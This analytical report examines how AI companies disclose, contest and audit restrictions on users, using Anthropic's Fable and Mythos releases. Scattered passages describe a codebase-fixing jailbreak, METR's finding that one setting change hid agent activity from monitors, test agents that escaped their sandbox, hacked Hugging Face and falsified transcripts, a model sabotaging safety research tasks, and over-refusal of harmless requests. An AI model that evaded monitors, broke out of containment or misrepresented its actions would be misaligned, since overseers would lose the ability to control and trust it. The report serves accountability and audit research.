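The last row uses Anthropic's estimate of the share of traffic that Fable 5's hidden safeguard would affect. Nobody could find such a safeguard by sampling ordinary requests. An engineer who already suspected that it covered the training of large models could write tasks only on that subject, which would put her tests near the top of the table. Even a vague public description of a restriction helps testers a great deal, because they then know where to look.

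### The missing reference

The tester still needs results from an unrestricted version of the model, and she usually can't get them because developers don't publish the weights of the leading closed models. The table shows what she could use for comparison.

| Reference | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Changes that a hosting company made to an open model | Unavailable for closed models |
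| Earlier answers from the same service | A restriction added since then | Misses anything present from launch |
| A vetted partner's version | The effect of the restriction, quite directly | The partner must be willing and contractually free to share results |
| An older model | A fall below the older model's level on one subject | Misses milder weakening |
| A reworded request to the same model | Whether the subject or wording affects the answer | The safeguard may flag both versions |

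Fable 5 had the safeguard from the first day, so earlier answers would have been useless for comparison. A partner with Mythos 5 would have needed to know whether the hidden safeguard was one of those Anthropic had lifted.

Combining the last two rows is probably the best an ordinary tester can do. She would write each task in two versions of equal difficulty, one that appears to concern frontier AI and one that appears to concern, say, weather forecasting. She would then give both versions to the new model and to an older one. If $s$ is the success rate, the quantity of interest is

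$$\Delta = (s_{\text{new, weather}} - s_{\text{new, AI}}) - (s_{\text{old, weather}} - s_{\text{old, AI}})$$

Suppose the new model solves 70% of the weather versions and 55% of the AI versions, while the older model solves 60% and 55%. The older model scores five points lower on the AI versions, so the tasks were not quite equally difficult. The new model scores 15 points lower, which leaves ten points that the difference in difficulty does not explain. Detecting a gap of ten points this way takes roughly 700 tasks in each of the four groups.

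Even then, a hidden safeguard would be only one possible explanation. The new model might have had less training on that subject, or its developer might have limited its abilities there during training, as Anthropic later did with Fable 5.2. The older model may also have its own restrictions. If the test finds no gap, the classifier may have detected the disguised version and flagged both. A suspicious result would justify pressing the company for an explanation, but it would not prove that the company had hidden a safeguard.

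### Why benchmark scores now mention fallback

Disclosed fallbacks create a simpler problem, which benchmark companies have started to address in the names they give their results. In *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, Artificial Analysis gives Anthropic's September 2026 model a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. "Max" is the effort setting, and "with fallback" means that fallback was on during the tests. Without those words, a customer might credit Opus 5.5 with answers it didn't write, or expect the same results from a program that has fallback turned off.

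The practice goes back to Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, recording a fallback on about 8% of the index's tasks. Anthropic had said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. The two figures are compatible because a session is a different unit from a task, and most of the fallbacks were on science questions, which ordinary customers ask much less often. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) also mentions that fallback was on. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that the fallback models had produced about 4% of the output tokens, the small pieces of text that models generate. This doesn't show that fallbacks had become half as common, because the earlier 8% was a share of tasks, not tokens.

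Overall scores can hide a severe restriction in one field from people choosing a model for work in that field. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI's overall score for Fable 5 fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, although the model had refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions.

The labels also get lost easily. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index in October, its summary listed the leading model as "Claude Opus 5.5 (max)", with no mention of fallback. The model scored 58 again, but on several different tests, and such changes make comparisons over time risky. For example, Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June, 60 in July and 62 in September, but Artificial Analysis had changed some of the tests in between, so the drop is not evidence that Anthropic weakened the model.

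### Risks to outside testers

Many of these tests look like misuse. A researcher may have to send requests about prohibited subjects to measure refusals. If she wants to compare distributions of answers, she asks the same questions repeatedly, much as someone trying to copy the model would. In either case, a company could end the study by closing her account, without having to sue.

Ordinary terms of use can also keep testers away. Anthropic required Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and the answers for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because the rule would have exposed its private questions. The foundation had good reason to protect them, since private questions are one of the few defenses against a company that recognizes a test. But a retention rule also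 helps a company investigate misuse, so Anthropic could have adopted it without wishing to avoid scrutiny.

The legal position in the United States is uncertain. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorized access to computers. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. The policy also concerns security flaws, so a study of whether a chatbot quietly gives worse answers may not qualify. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on bypassing technical protections. It found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms.

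*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue these researchers, and a technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. The second commitment matters more for detecting hidden restrictions, since a tester who loses her account can't finish or repeat the measurement.

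Someone who wants help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher, so the proposal would have independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers. It would also give people whose accounts are suspended a fair appeal. Companies could still block dangerous answers, because researchers studying restrictions can record a refusal without seeing the prohibited content.

Vetting can distort this kind of research. If a company knows which accounts belong to testers, it may treat them differently, perhaps unintentionally, since vetted accounts often get fewer restrictions. Researchers would then learn little about the service an ordinary customer receives. A university could instead vet the researchers, keep the list of test accounts confidential, and identify an account to the company only after it is suspended. The company would have to trust the university's vetting, but researchers would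 be testing the same service that other customers get.

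## What do companies disclose at each stage of a release, and can users contest a restriction?

AI companies disclose quite a lot when they announce a model, usually including which subjects they restrict and why. They disclose much less about individual decisions and how often those decisions are wrong. A security firm that wants a less restricted model can apply and expect an answer within days, but a student whose harmless question triggers a classifier can do little more than rephrase it and press a feedback button.

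Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models are the best case to study because within a few months they went through a limited preview, a public release, a government-ordered suspension and several later changes.

### A preview for selected organizations

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The announcement did not name the more than 40 other organizations that got access.

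Anthropic gave the public a fairly full account of its reasons. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and described three that maintainers had since fixed. It also published a system card, although hardly anyone could use the model, and promised a public report on the project within 90 days.

For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. It is practically impossible to recover the document from the string or to find a different document that produces the same string. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company did not change them. A company could also publish a hash of a classifier's rules on launch day and show the rules to an auditor later. The auditor could then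 confirm that nobody had rewritten them after a complaint, but the hash would not prove that the classifier follows them.

Organizations outside the preview learned roughly who had priority. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) described an initial allow-list that favored companies and open-source maintainers whose software affects hundreds of millions of users. Maintainers could apply through an existing Anthropic program, but the announcement described no such route for a regional hospital or a small security firm. In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that some were in healthcare, power and water.

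A limited preview is unfair to some of the people it leaves out, but it doesn't deceive them. For example, a hospital that was not on the preview list knew it was using a different model.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

That became less clear in June, when Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic told the public in the launch announcement that three visible safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but it disclosed the hidden safeguard only in the system card. Organizations that already had Mythos Preview learned that they could upgrade to Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and biologists learned that a small number of them would soon get a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

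Customers cannot reliably tell from the two names which safeguards are on. In its announcement, Anthropic called the planned version for biologists Fable 5 with some safeguards removed in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. In its developer documentation, Anthropic also misleadingly told customers who could not get Mythos 5 that they could use Fable 5, which "offers the same capabilities". This is true of the underlying model, but it is of little use to a security engineer whose requests go to Opus 4.8.

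Benchmark tables can cause the same confusion. On the product page for a later model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the column for Fable 5.2 includes a score of 76.3% on a cybersecurity test, but a label shows that the score belongs to Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organizations can use. The column also contains labeled Mythos 5.2 scores for another cybersecurity test and a protein design test, and the page gives no Fable 5.2 score for any of the three. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the difference between the two models reflects tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On the one test with both scores, Fable 5.2 got 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 got 75.3%, so the table shows the safeguards' effect on performance only where it is small.

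In September, OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions to selected testers. Its published policy is to give higher-risk accounts a more cautious model, but a customer can't tell from the policy how the company has assessed her account.

Anthropic said its 30-day retention rule, which applied to both of its June models, was meant partly to reduce false positives. The retained records could also help a user who complains quickly about a mistaken block. If a user discovers the problem two months later, the evidence will probably be gone unless the user kept a copy.

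### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI and advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality.

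Anthropic told users about the order the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order had arrived at 5:21pm and that the company's other models would keep working. The government's letter had not specified the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, which it described as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company apologized to customers and promised more details within 24 hours, but could not say when the suspended models would return.

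This notice was good in most respects because it separated what Anthropic knew from what it was guessing, but users got the government's reasons only from a company that disagreed with them. Anthropic wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed involved "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that researchers at Amazon had found the method and that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic also reported that every other model it tested could write the same code, including some much weaker ones. The exploit code may therefore have added little danger, but the first statement should have mentioned it.

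The government explained its decision to the public in much less detail. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Customers could not learn from his post what had been wrong with the model or what had changed.

Anthropic did describe the difference when Fable 5 returned on July 1. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. A user whose request triggered it would see a notice and get an answer from Opus 4.8. The company warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not estimate how many, so a programmer could not tell whether to expect one extra interruption a month or several a day.

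Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved the restoration on June 26, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners in the US and abroad.

The government also gained information that users did not. Anthropic promised designated officials early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the officials could test both before release. It also promised to tell them about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it built in response. It did not promise to tell users how often the new classifier was wrong.

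Anthropic and several other companies were drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, described in the same post, that could make future suspensions easier to understand. It would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability because weaker models could do the same things. If an outside body published the score, users would not have to rely on the company or the government for this judgment.

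### What a restricted user sees now

A user who sees a fallback notice can switch back to the stronger model, but her original message stays in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing the message first.

Users can turn off automatic model switching with the "Switch models when a message is flagged" option, which is under "Capabilities" in Claude's settings and in Claude Code's configuration menu. When the option is off, the user can edit a flagged request and try again, or send it to a less capable model. The microbiology teacher might prefer this, because she can reword a question before a weaker model answers it. A programmer who leaves a long task running overnight would probably leave the option on.

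An earlier message in Claude Code was less tactful. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, by the security researcher Helton, reproduces a message telling him that his request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". The message also named the restriction, linked to a form for legitimate security work and suggested another model, so he knew what had happened and what to do. But Anthropic had accused him of a probable violation when it didn't know who he was, and it approved him for "Dual-use cybersecurity activities" a few days after he registered.

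Anthropic has added to the reason codes it sends developers. A billing guide for Fable 5 listed three. A June version of Anthropic's main guide to refusals added one for work on competing AI models. The current version lists five, and the record of each fallback now includes the reason, which the June version left out.

| Code | What it covers | Does Anthropic charge for a block before any output? |
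|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits and similar help | No |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods and similar help | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Getting the model to reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

Automatic switching is off by default for developers. If they turn it on, they can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose. Anthropic does not publish its choices in its list of models, so developers who let it choose find out which model it chose only when the answer arrives. A hospital that has tested one fallback model for safety would do better to name that model.

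### Paying for a blocked request

In June, Anthropic neither charged for requests it blocked before the model produced any output nor counted them toward the customer's rate limit, the cap on how much a customer can send in a given period. Now every blocked request counts toward the limit, and customers pay for blocks under three of the five codes. Anthropic says it made the change because free refusals help people who probe its safeguards on a large scale.

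The charge for a blocked request rises with its length, so honest customers with large files pay more per attempt than an adversary who can keep the test short. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens. At that price, a developer whose app sends 50,000 tokens of lecture notes would pay 50 cents if the biology classifier blocked the request by mistake, plus the price of the weaker model's answer. An adversary probing the same classifier with 500-token messages would pay half a cent each time, or $50 for 10,000 attempts. The charge may still deter some real attacks, which often need much longer conversations.

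Anthropic gives customers a credit for part of the cost of moving a conversation to a second model, but its help pages list no refund for requests that it later recognizes as harmless. The sums are usually small, but it is odd for customers to pay for a company's mistakes, especially when the company justifies the charge with unpublished error rates.

### Changes after release

Restrictions can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic handled such a change fairly well when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August. It announced that users would get more help with symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, while virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model. In a dated entry on its help page, it also reported that the update had reached its own apps and platform on August 6 and would reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services later.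 Until then, biologists using Fable 5 could get different amounts of help depending on where they had bought it.

One change was harder to follow. At launch, Anthropic promised that Opus 4.8 would answer requests flagged as attempts at distillation. The current developer guide recommends no fallback for requests to reproduce the model's reasoning, so a developer who relied on the launch announcement would not expect a refusal.

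The product page for Fable 5.2 leaves out something more important. Its safeguards section covers cybersecurity and biology but doesn't mention that Anthropic limited the model's AI research abilities in training, which a company spokesman confirmed in November. Elsewhere on the page, Anthropic recommends the model for machine-learning research. A model with limited abilities can still be good at that work, and the page does refer readers to the system card. But a machine-learning team deciding whether to buy access would want to know about this limit more than any other.

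### Applying for a less restricted model

Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. The cybersecurity program originally offered one level of access to some Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic replaced this with three tiers, which also cover Mythos 5.1, and moved participants in the original preview into a "Specialized Access" tier. Anthropic says customers on the free plan can't apply.

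Anthropic has given applicants a target time for decisions, which it does not do for ordinary complaints. In an earlier version of the rules, it aimed to answer within two business days. Helton waited a few days. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked in the morning and was approved three hours after applying.

These are only two cases, and people who write publicly about security are probably easier to vet than most. AppSec Santa suspected that approval depended on public work connected to a specific organization, such as published research, conference talks or a firm with customers. This is an outsider's guess based on the early applicants, but if it is right, a student or newcomer to the field could have a legitimate purpose and no way to show it. Anthropic's product pages direct people to the programs but don't give acceptance rates. Rates broken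 down by type of applicant would help settle the question.

Applicants may also have to give up some privacy. The early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts and answers. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, a help page for a coding tool that offers Claude, warns that the tool's usual privacy mode can't cover requests to verified models. A company that lifts a safeguard can reasonably want to see how people use the model without it. But the people who most need security help often work with confidential code, and some of their contracts may forbid them to share it. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule for some existing customers and is developing a way to run its monitoring inside a customer's own systems.

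OpenAI also has a program, Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's program and applied to Anthropic's, describes the two as similar.

Admitted customers still face some restrictions. Anthropic told an applicant in a letter published by Fintable (2026) that it would still block ransomware development, regardless of a customer's status.

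### Reporting a mistake and appealing

In the same letter, Anthropic offers admitted customers a better remedy than ordinary users get. If these customers think a classifier has wrongly blocked work within the scope of their approval, they can fill in a form, and Anthropic's team will "review the specific block". Ordinary users can press "Send feedback". Anthropic says these reports help it improve its safeguards, but doesn't promise a reply. Ordinary users also have the least evidence that their work is legitimate, so they need a review more than customers Anthropic has already vetted.

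A review of one block often comes too late to help with the user's current task. Its main value is that it can prevent the same mistake later, if the company retrains the classifier or adjusts the user's account. The company could tell the user whether it agreed with her and whether it changed anything.

People whose accounts have been closed have a more formal remedy. Anthropic provides an appeal form, which they can reach only by logging in with the closed account. OpenAI accepts appeals by email. Its *Transparency & content moderation* states that the company "may notify you with details and reasons" after acting against a user, and may reassess the decision. The company promises only to reverse the action if an appeal succeeds. It also warns that misuse of the complaints process, such as clearly unfounded notices, may lead to further action.

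OpenAI's examples of such actions include issuing warnings, limiting access and closing accounts, but not refusing a single request or rerouting a message to another model. A ChatGPT user who objected to the rerouting in September 2025 could have written to the same address, but could not have been sure that the appeals process covered her complaint.

Published results are most useful when they let outsiders estimate how often a company is wrong. When Anthropic (2025) launched its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices, it began publishing the numbers of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. This was an improvement, but the numbers are easy to misinterpret. Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts, 2,000 of them by mistake. Half of the wrongly banned users appeal, along with 4,000 people who did break the rules, and the company restores 800 accounts, all of them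 wrongly banned. Then 16% of appeals succeed and the company reverses 0.8% of its bans, but the error rate is 2%. Outsiders can't calculate that rate from the published numbers, because 1,000 of the wrongly banned users never appealed and another 200 appealed without success.

The metrics Anthropic announced for the Hub did not include mistaken blocks by classifiers, which probably affect many more people than bans do. A count of complaints would have the same weakness as a count of appeals, but checking a random sample of blocks would avoid it.

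### System cards and rules for the model's behavior

System cards are the longest public documents about restrictions, and one of the few outside reviews of them found serious gaps. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the best benchmark results because those results depended on internal software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. It found the same practice at other companies.

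The reviewers also thought that the card's summary was more reassuring than its contents. According to Simula, the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result but gave it little prominence, placing it beneath a positive headline. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% is very different from a rise from 10% to 70%. Still, readers of the summary should not have to search for a result like that. The reviewers saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about comparisons with other models and about test questions that had leaked into training data, though it disclosed less about the leaked questions than it used to.

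A card also describes a model mainly as it was at launch. Anthropic announced the new cybersecurity classifier in one blog post and the biology update in another, and explained the charges for blocked requests in its help pages and developer guide. A customer who wanted to know all the current restrictions on Fable 5 would have to find and combine these documents, and decide which was right when two conflicted.

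Published rules for a model's own behavior can't ensure that users are told about every restriction. Claude's constitution asks it to admit where its help falls short, but Claude can do that only if it knows about the shortfall. If separate software has altered its activations or sent the request elsewhere, Claude may not know, so the company has to notify the user.

### What a complete disclosure would contain

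A company could put most of the information in the table on one dated page for each model and keep the old versions available. Notices about particular requests would still have to appear in the product. Nothing in the table requires a company to reveal a classifier's threshold or the exact wording of its rules.

| Stage | What the public should learn | What admitted users should learn | What excluded or restricted users should learn |
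|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview | Why the company is withholding the model, how it chooses participants and when it will review the decision | Which safeguards are off and what data the company keeps | Whether they can apply, and which available model comes closest |
| Trusted access | The criteria, the usual waiting time and the numbers of applications and approvals | What their approval covers and what the company still blocks | Why the company rejected them and how to appeal |
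| General release | Every restricted subject, what happens to flagged requests, and error rates with a definition of an error | How their version differs from the public one | Which benchmark scores they can't expect to get |
| A restricted request | Regular totals of blocks, complaints and confirmed mistakes, by subject | Whether the request was outside their approval or the block may be a mistake | That the company restricted the request, a broad reason, which model answered, any charge and how to contest the decision |
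| A later change | What changed, on which services, from what date, and the expected effect on harmless requests | Whether their approval still applies | Whether it is worth retrying work that the company blocked before |
| A suspension | Who ordered it, the legal basis, what the company knows about the reason and when it will next give an update | When each group will regain access | Which model they can use meanwhile, and what happens to unfinished work and payments |

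## What would an independent audit of restrictions check, and who could do it?

An independent audit would need to check whether a company has disclosed all its restrictions, whether users get the notices it promised, and whether its safeguards make errors about as often as it claims. It should also check whether the restrictions damage unrelated work or treat competitors unfairly. Auditors could do most of this with familiar methods if companies let them see the right records. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who would have that kind of access. But the plans for these evaluators mainly address the risk of developers losing control of their own AI systems, and include little about restrictions on users.

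### Is the list of restrictions complete?

Most promises about restrictions are too vague to audit as written. To test the promise that "users will be informed whenever this occurs", an auditor first has to decide what counts as an intervention and as informing someone, and which apps and dates the promise covers.

To check that a published list of restrictions is complete, an auditor should start from the company's systems and work back to the list, because starting from the list would only confirm that the restrictions on it exist. She would follow a request through the software that handles it and write down every component that can block the request, change its wording, send it to another model or alter the model while it answers. Anything she finds that isn't on the list is an undisclosed restriction.

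An auditor would need the record of past changes as well as the current settings, because a restriction may be active only briefly, as with Anthropic's hidden safeguard for Fable 5, which lasted about two days. She would also need to interview staff and look at training records, because examining only the classifiers would not reveal limits imposed during training, such as those Anthropic placed on Fable 5.2's AI research abilities.

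An early test of Anthropic's internal systems shows why auditors need more than documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in March 2026 the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. METR found that changing one software setting made the agents' activity appear to come from a different source, so the monitors would probably ignore it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. These monitors watch Anthropic's agents, not its customers, but an undisclosed restriction on customers could be just as hard to find from outside.

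### Does every intervention produce a notice?

Suppose a company's log for one month contains a million interventions, and the company claims that every one produced a notice. An auditor picks 3,000 at random and finds a notice for each of them. If a share $p$ of all the logged interventions had no notice, the chance of this result would be

$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

This chance falls to 5% when $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000}$, which is about 0.001. So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of the logged interventions lacked a notice, though that could still be 1,000 people. If she had found one missing notice in her sample, the upper bound would have been about 0.16%.

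An average this good can hide a complete failure in one place. If a small app accounts for 0.05% of the interventions and never shows a notice, a random sample of 3,000 has a 22% chance of including none of that app's interventions, in which case the company would pass. The auditor should therefore take a separate sample from each app, cloud service and type of restriction. For apps made by other companies, she may be able to confirm only that Anthropic sent the refusal code, since the developer decides what to show the user.

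The calculation also depends on the log containing every intervention, which is a much bigger assumption. If the log omits a share $m$ of them, and the omitted ones also had no notices, the upper bound on the missing-notice rate becomes

$$m + (1-m) \times 0.001$$

If the log omits 10% of the interventions, the true rate of missing notices could be just over 10%, yet the auditor would still find 3,000 notices out of 3,000. A larger sample would not help, because she can't draw an intervention that isn't in the log. Missing notices and missing log entries are also quite likely to occur together. If the software creates both in the same step, a fault in that step would prevent both.

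Gaps of this size occur even when no one is trying to hide anything. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because some test environments had reset and some runs had ended early. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, the agents had used tricks that could make the record differ from what they had done.

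A small gap in monitoring can be serious if it's in the wrong place. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests where the Hugging Face attack began.

An auditor can look for interventions that the log omits partly by comparing it with records the company keeps for other reasons. If the billing system shows that Opus 4.8 answered 50,000 requests from people who had selected Fable 5, but the log contains only 45,000 fallbacks, the company has 5,000 cases to explain. This works less well for a safeguard that weakens answers without switching models, because the billing records would look normal.

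She can also send requests that she knows the classifier will flag, then check that each one appears in the log and produces a notice. She must send these requests through every route that customers use. METR found that Anthropic's monitors covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, and that they also missed calls to subagents, the helper programs that do parts of an agent's work. If METR had sent all its test traffic through the main Claude Code program, the monitors would have seemed to work. Anthropic fixed the subagent problem within 24 hours of hearing about it.

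### Are the error rates accurate for everyone?

A company could correctly report that 20% of its flags are mistakes even if half of its flags on Vietnamese messages are. The auditor therefore needs a separate figure for each combination of major language and profession. To estimate the share of mistaken flags to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, she needs at most 97 flagged requests from each group. Ten languages and six professions make 60 groups, or at most 5,820 requests. If two experts each spend five minutes on every request, the work takes about 970 hours. A large AI company can afford that, but some of the experts, such as a toxicologist who reads Vietnamese, may take a long time to find.

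Companies rarely know a user's profession. The auditor could use the subject of the request as a rough substitute, or recruit volunteers to share their blocked requests. She should also ask the experts to judge requests without seeing what the classifier decided, and report how often they disagreed with each other, because a claimed error rate of 2% is hard to trust if two biologists disagree on a third of the cases.

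Privacy is a greater difficulty, because this check requires someone to read what customers wrote. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, with exceptions to protect customers' sensitive data. Those exceptions are sensible when an evaluator is studying how a company manages its own agents, but they could exclude the main evidence about mistaken blocks.

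Prepared requests would reduce the need to read customers' messages. The auditor could have professionals write 1,000 harmless questions, translate them into ten languages, and run the classifier on all of them. If it flagged 40 of the English versions and 90 of the Vietnamese ones, she would know that it treated the languages differently. To learn how often Vietnamese users actually get blocked, she would still need a smaller sample of real messages, because the translated questions may not resemble theirs. She could read that sample with names removed, on a company laptop in a supervised room.

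### Does a safeguard affect unrelated work?

An auditor inside the company can run the same model on the same tasks with a safeguard on and off, while outside testers almost never have access to the unrestricted version. She can also hold constant the random choices the model makes as it writes, so that fewer of the differences between the two sets of results are due to chance.

Suppose she gives Fable 5 a set of 5,000 programming tasks that have nothing to do with building AI models. Most of them turn out the same way in both runs. The model solves 120 tasks only when the safeguard is off and 80 only when it is on. If $b$ and $c$ are these two numbers, a standard test statistic is

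$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Here $z$ is 40 divided by the square root of 200, or about 2.8. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 200 tries, so the safeguard probably does reduce the share of tasks the model solves, here by 0.8 percentage points. An outsider comparing two separate sets of tasks would need about 52,000 tasks in each to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small drop, assuming the model normally solves 70% of them.

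An auditor could have used this method to test Anthropic's claim that the hidden safeguard had "minimal behavioral impact", if the company had first defined "minimal". A loss of 0.8 points may not matter to someone writing a web page, but it could matter if most of the loss fell on one kind of task. The auditor should therefore include many tasks close to the restricted subject, such as statistical modeling and ordinary chip design, where side effects are most likely.

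### Does the company apply the published rule to its competitors?

To check this, the auditor could take 2,000 requests from rival laboratories' accounts and have software rerun them as if they came from an ordinary customer. If the classifier blocked 150 requests the first time and 60 the second, the account must have influenced the decision. The auditor would then compare that result with the published rule. Rivals would object to anyone at Anthropic reading their research questions, so the software should report only whether each decision changed.

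The auditor would also have to examine the settings attached to each account, the decisions on applications for trusted access, and any exemption for the company's own staff. Records of who requested a change, and why, could show whether the sales department was involved. Staff interviews could help too, but Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. The auditor can establish fairly reliably whether a company followed its rule, but will have much more trouble establishing why the company adopted it.

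A dishonest company could also behave well only while the auditor is watching. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), discussed this "Volkswagen problem" in a Lawfare interview (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Volkswagen used software that recognized emissions tests and made its cars run more cleanly during them. An AI company could similarly change how a hidden safeguard behaves during an audit. The auditor can use accounts that the company can't identify, as outside testers should, and check that the settings she sees are the ones handling customers' requests at that moment.

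### Do existing proposals cover restrictions on users?

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), give the most detailed plan for embedded evaluation. Under their plan, evaluators would use the company's systems, question its staff and read its internal documents, because each source can reveal errors in the others. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to explain why to the evaluators. The evaluators would be at the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. One senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board.

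The plan is mainly about how companies use AI internally. At a minimum, evaluators would examine how a company monitors its own agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended. An appendix lists six further uses, including protecting the model's weights from theft and checking compliance with any future agreement to slow down AI development. None covers restrictions on users directly. The closest is an assessment of whether a company's safety decisions match its published policies, which could include notices if the company had promised them in those policies. The list is not meant to be complete, so the omission reflects the plan's emphasis, not an objection to auditing restrictions.

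Under the GovAI plan, evaluators ask how much activity each monitoring system covers, how accurate it is, and what happens after it flags something. These questions would also work well for auditing a biology classifier. An auditor could ask how accurate the classifier is, including how often its flags are mistaken, since Charnock and colleagues count false positives as failures too.

But their system for escalating problems would need to change. They would send findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, who may well have approved the restriction being audited. And 1,000 students who got worse answers might not count as a serious safety concern, so the finding might never reach the board. An audit of restrictions should also give the company a deadline for telling the affected users.

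The letter from the AI Evaluator Forum is broader and much shorter. Its signatories want evaluators to examine companies' "safeguard practices" as well as their training, deployment and oversight, which would easily cover restrictions on users, but they don't mention notices or mistaken refusals. They write that embedded evaluation should complement wider access for independent researchers, not replace it. The signatories include Nathan Lambert, who had criticized Anthropic's hidden safeguard in June, and the heads of Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, whose companies already measure the effects of refusals and fallbacks. All three signed in a personal capacity.

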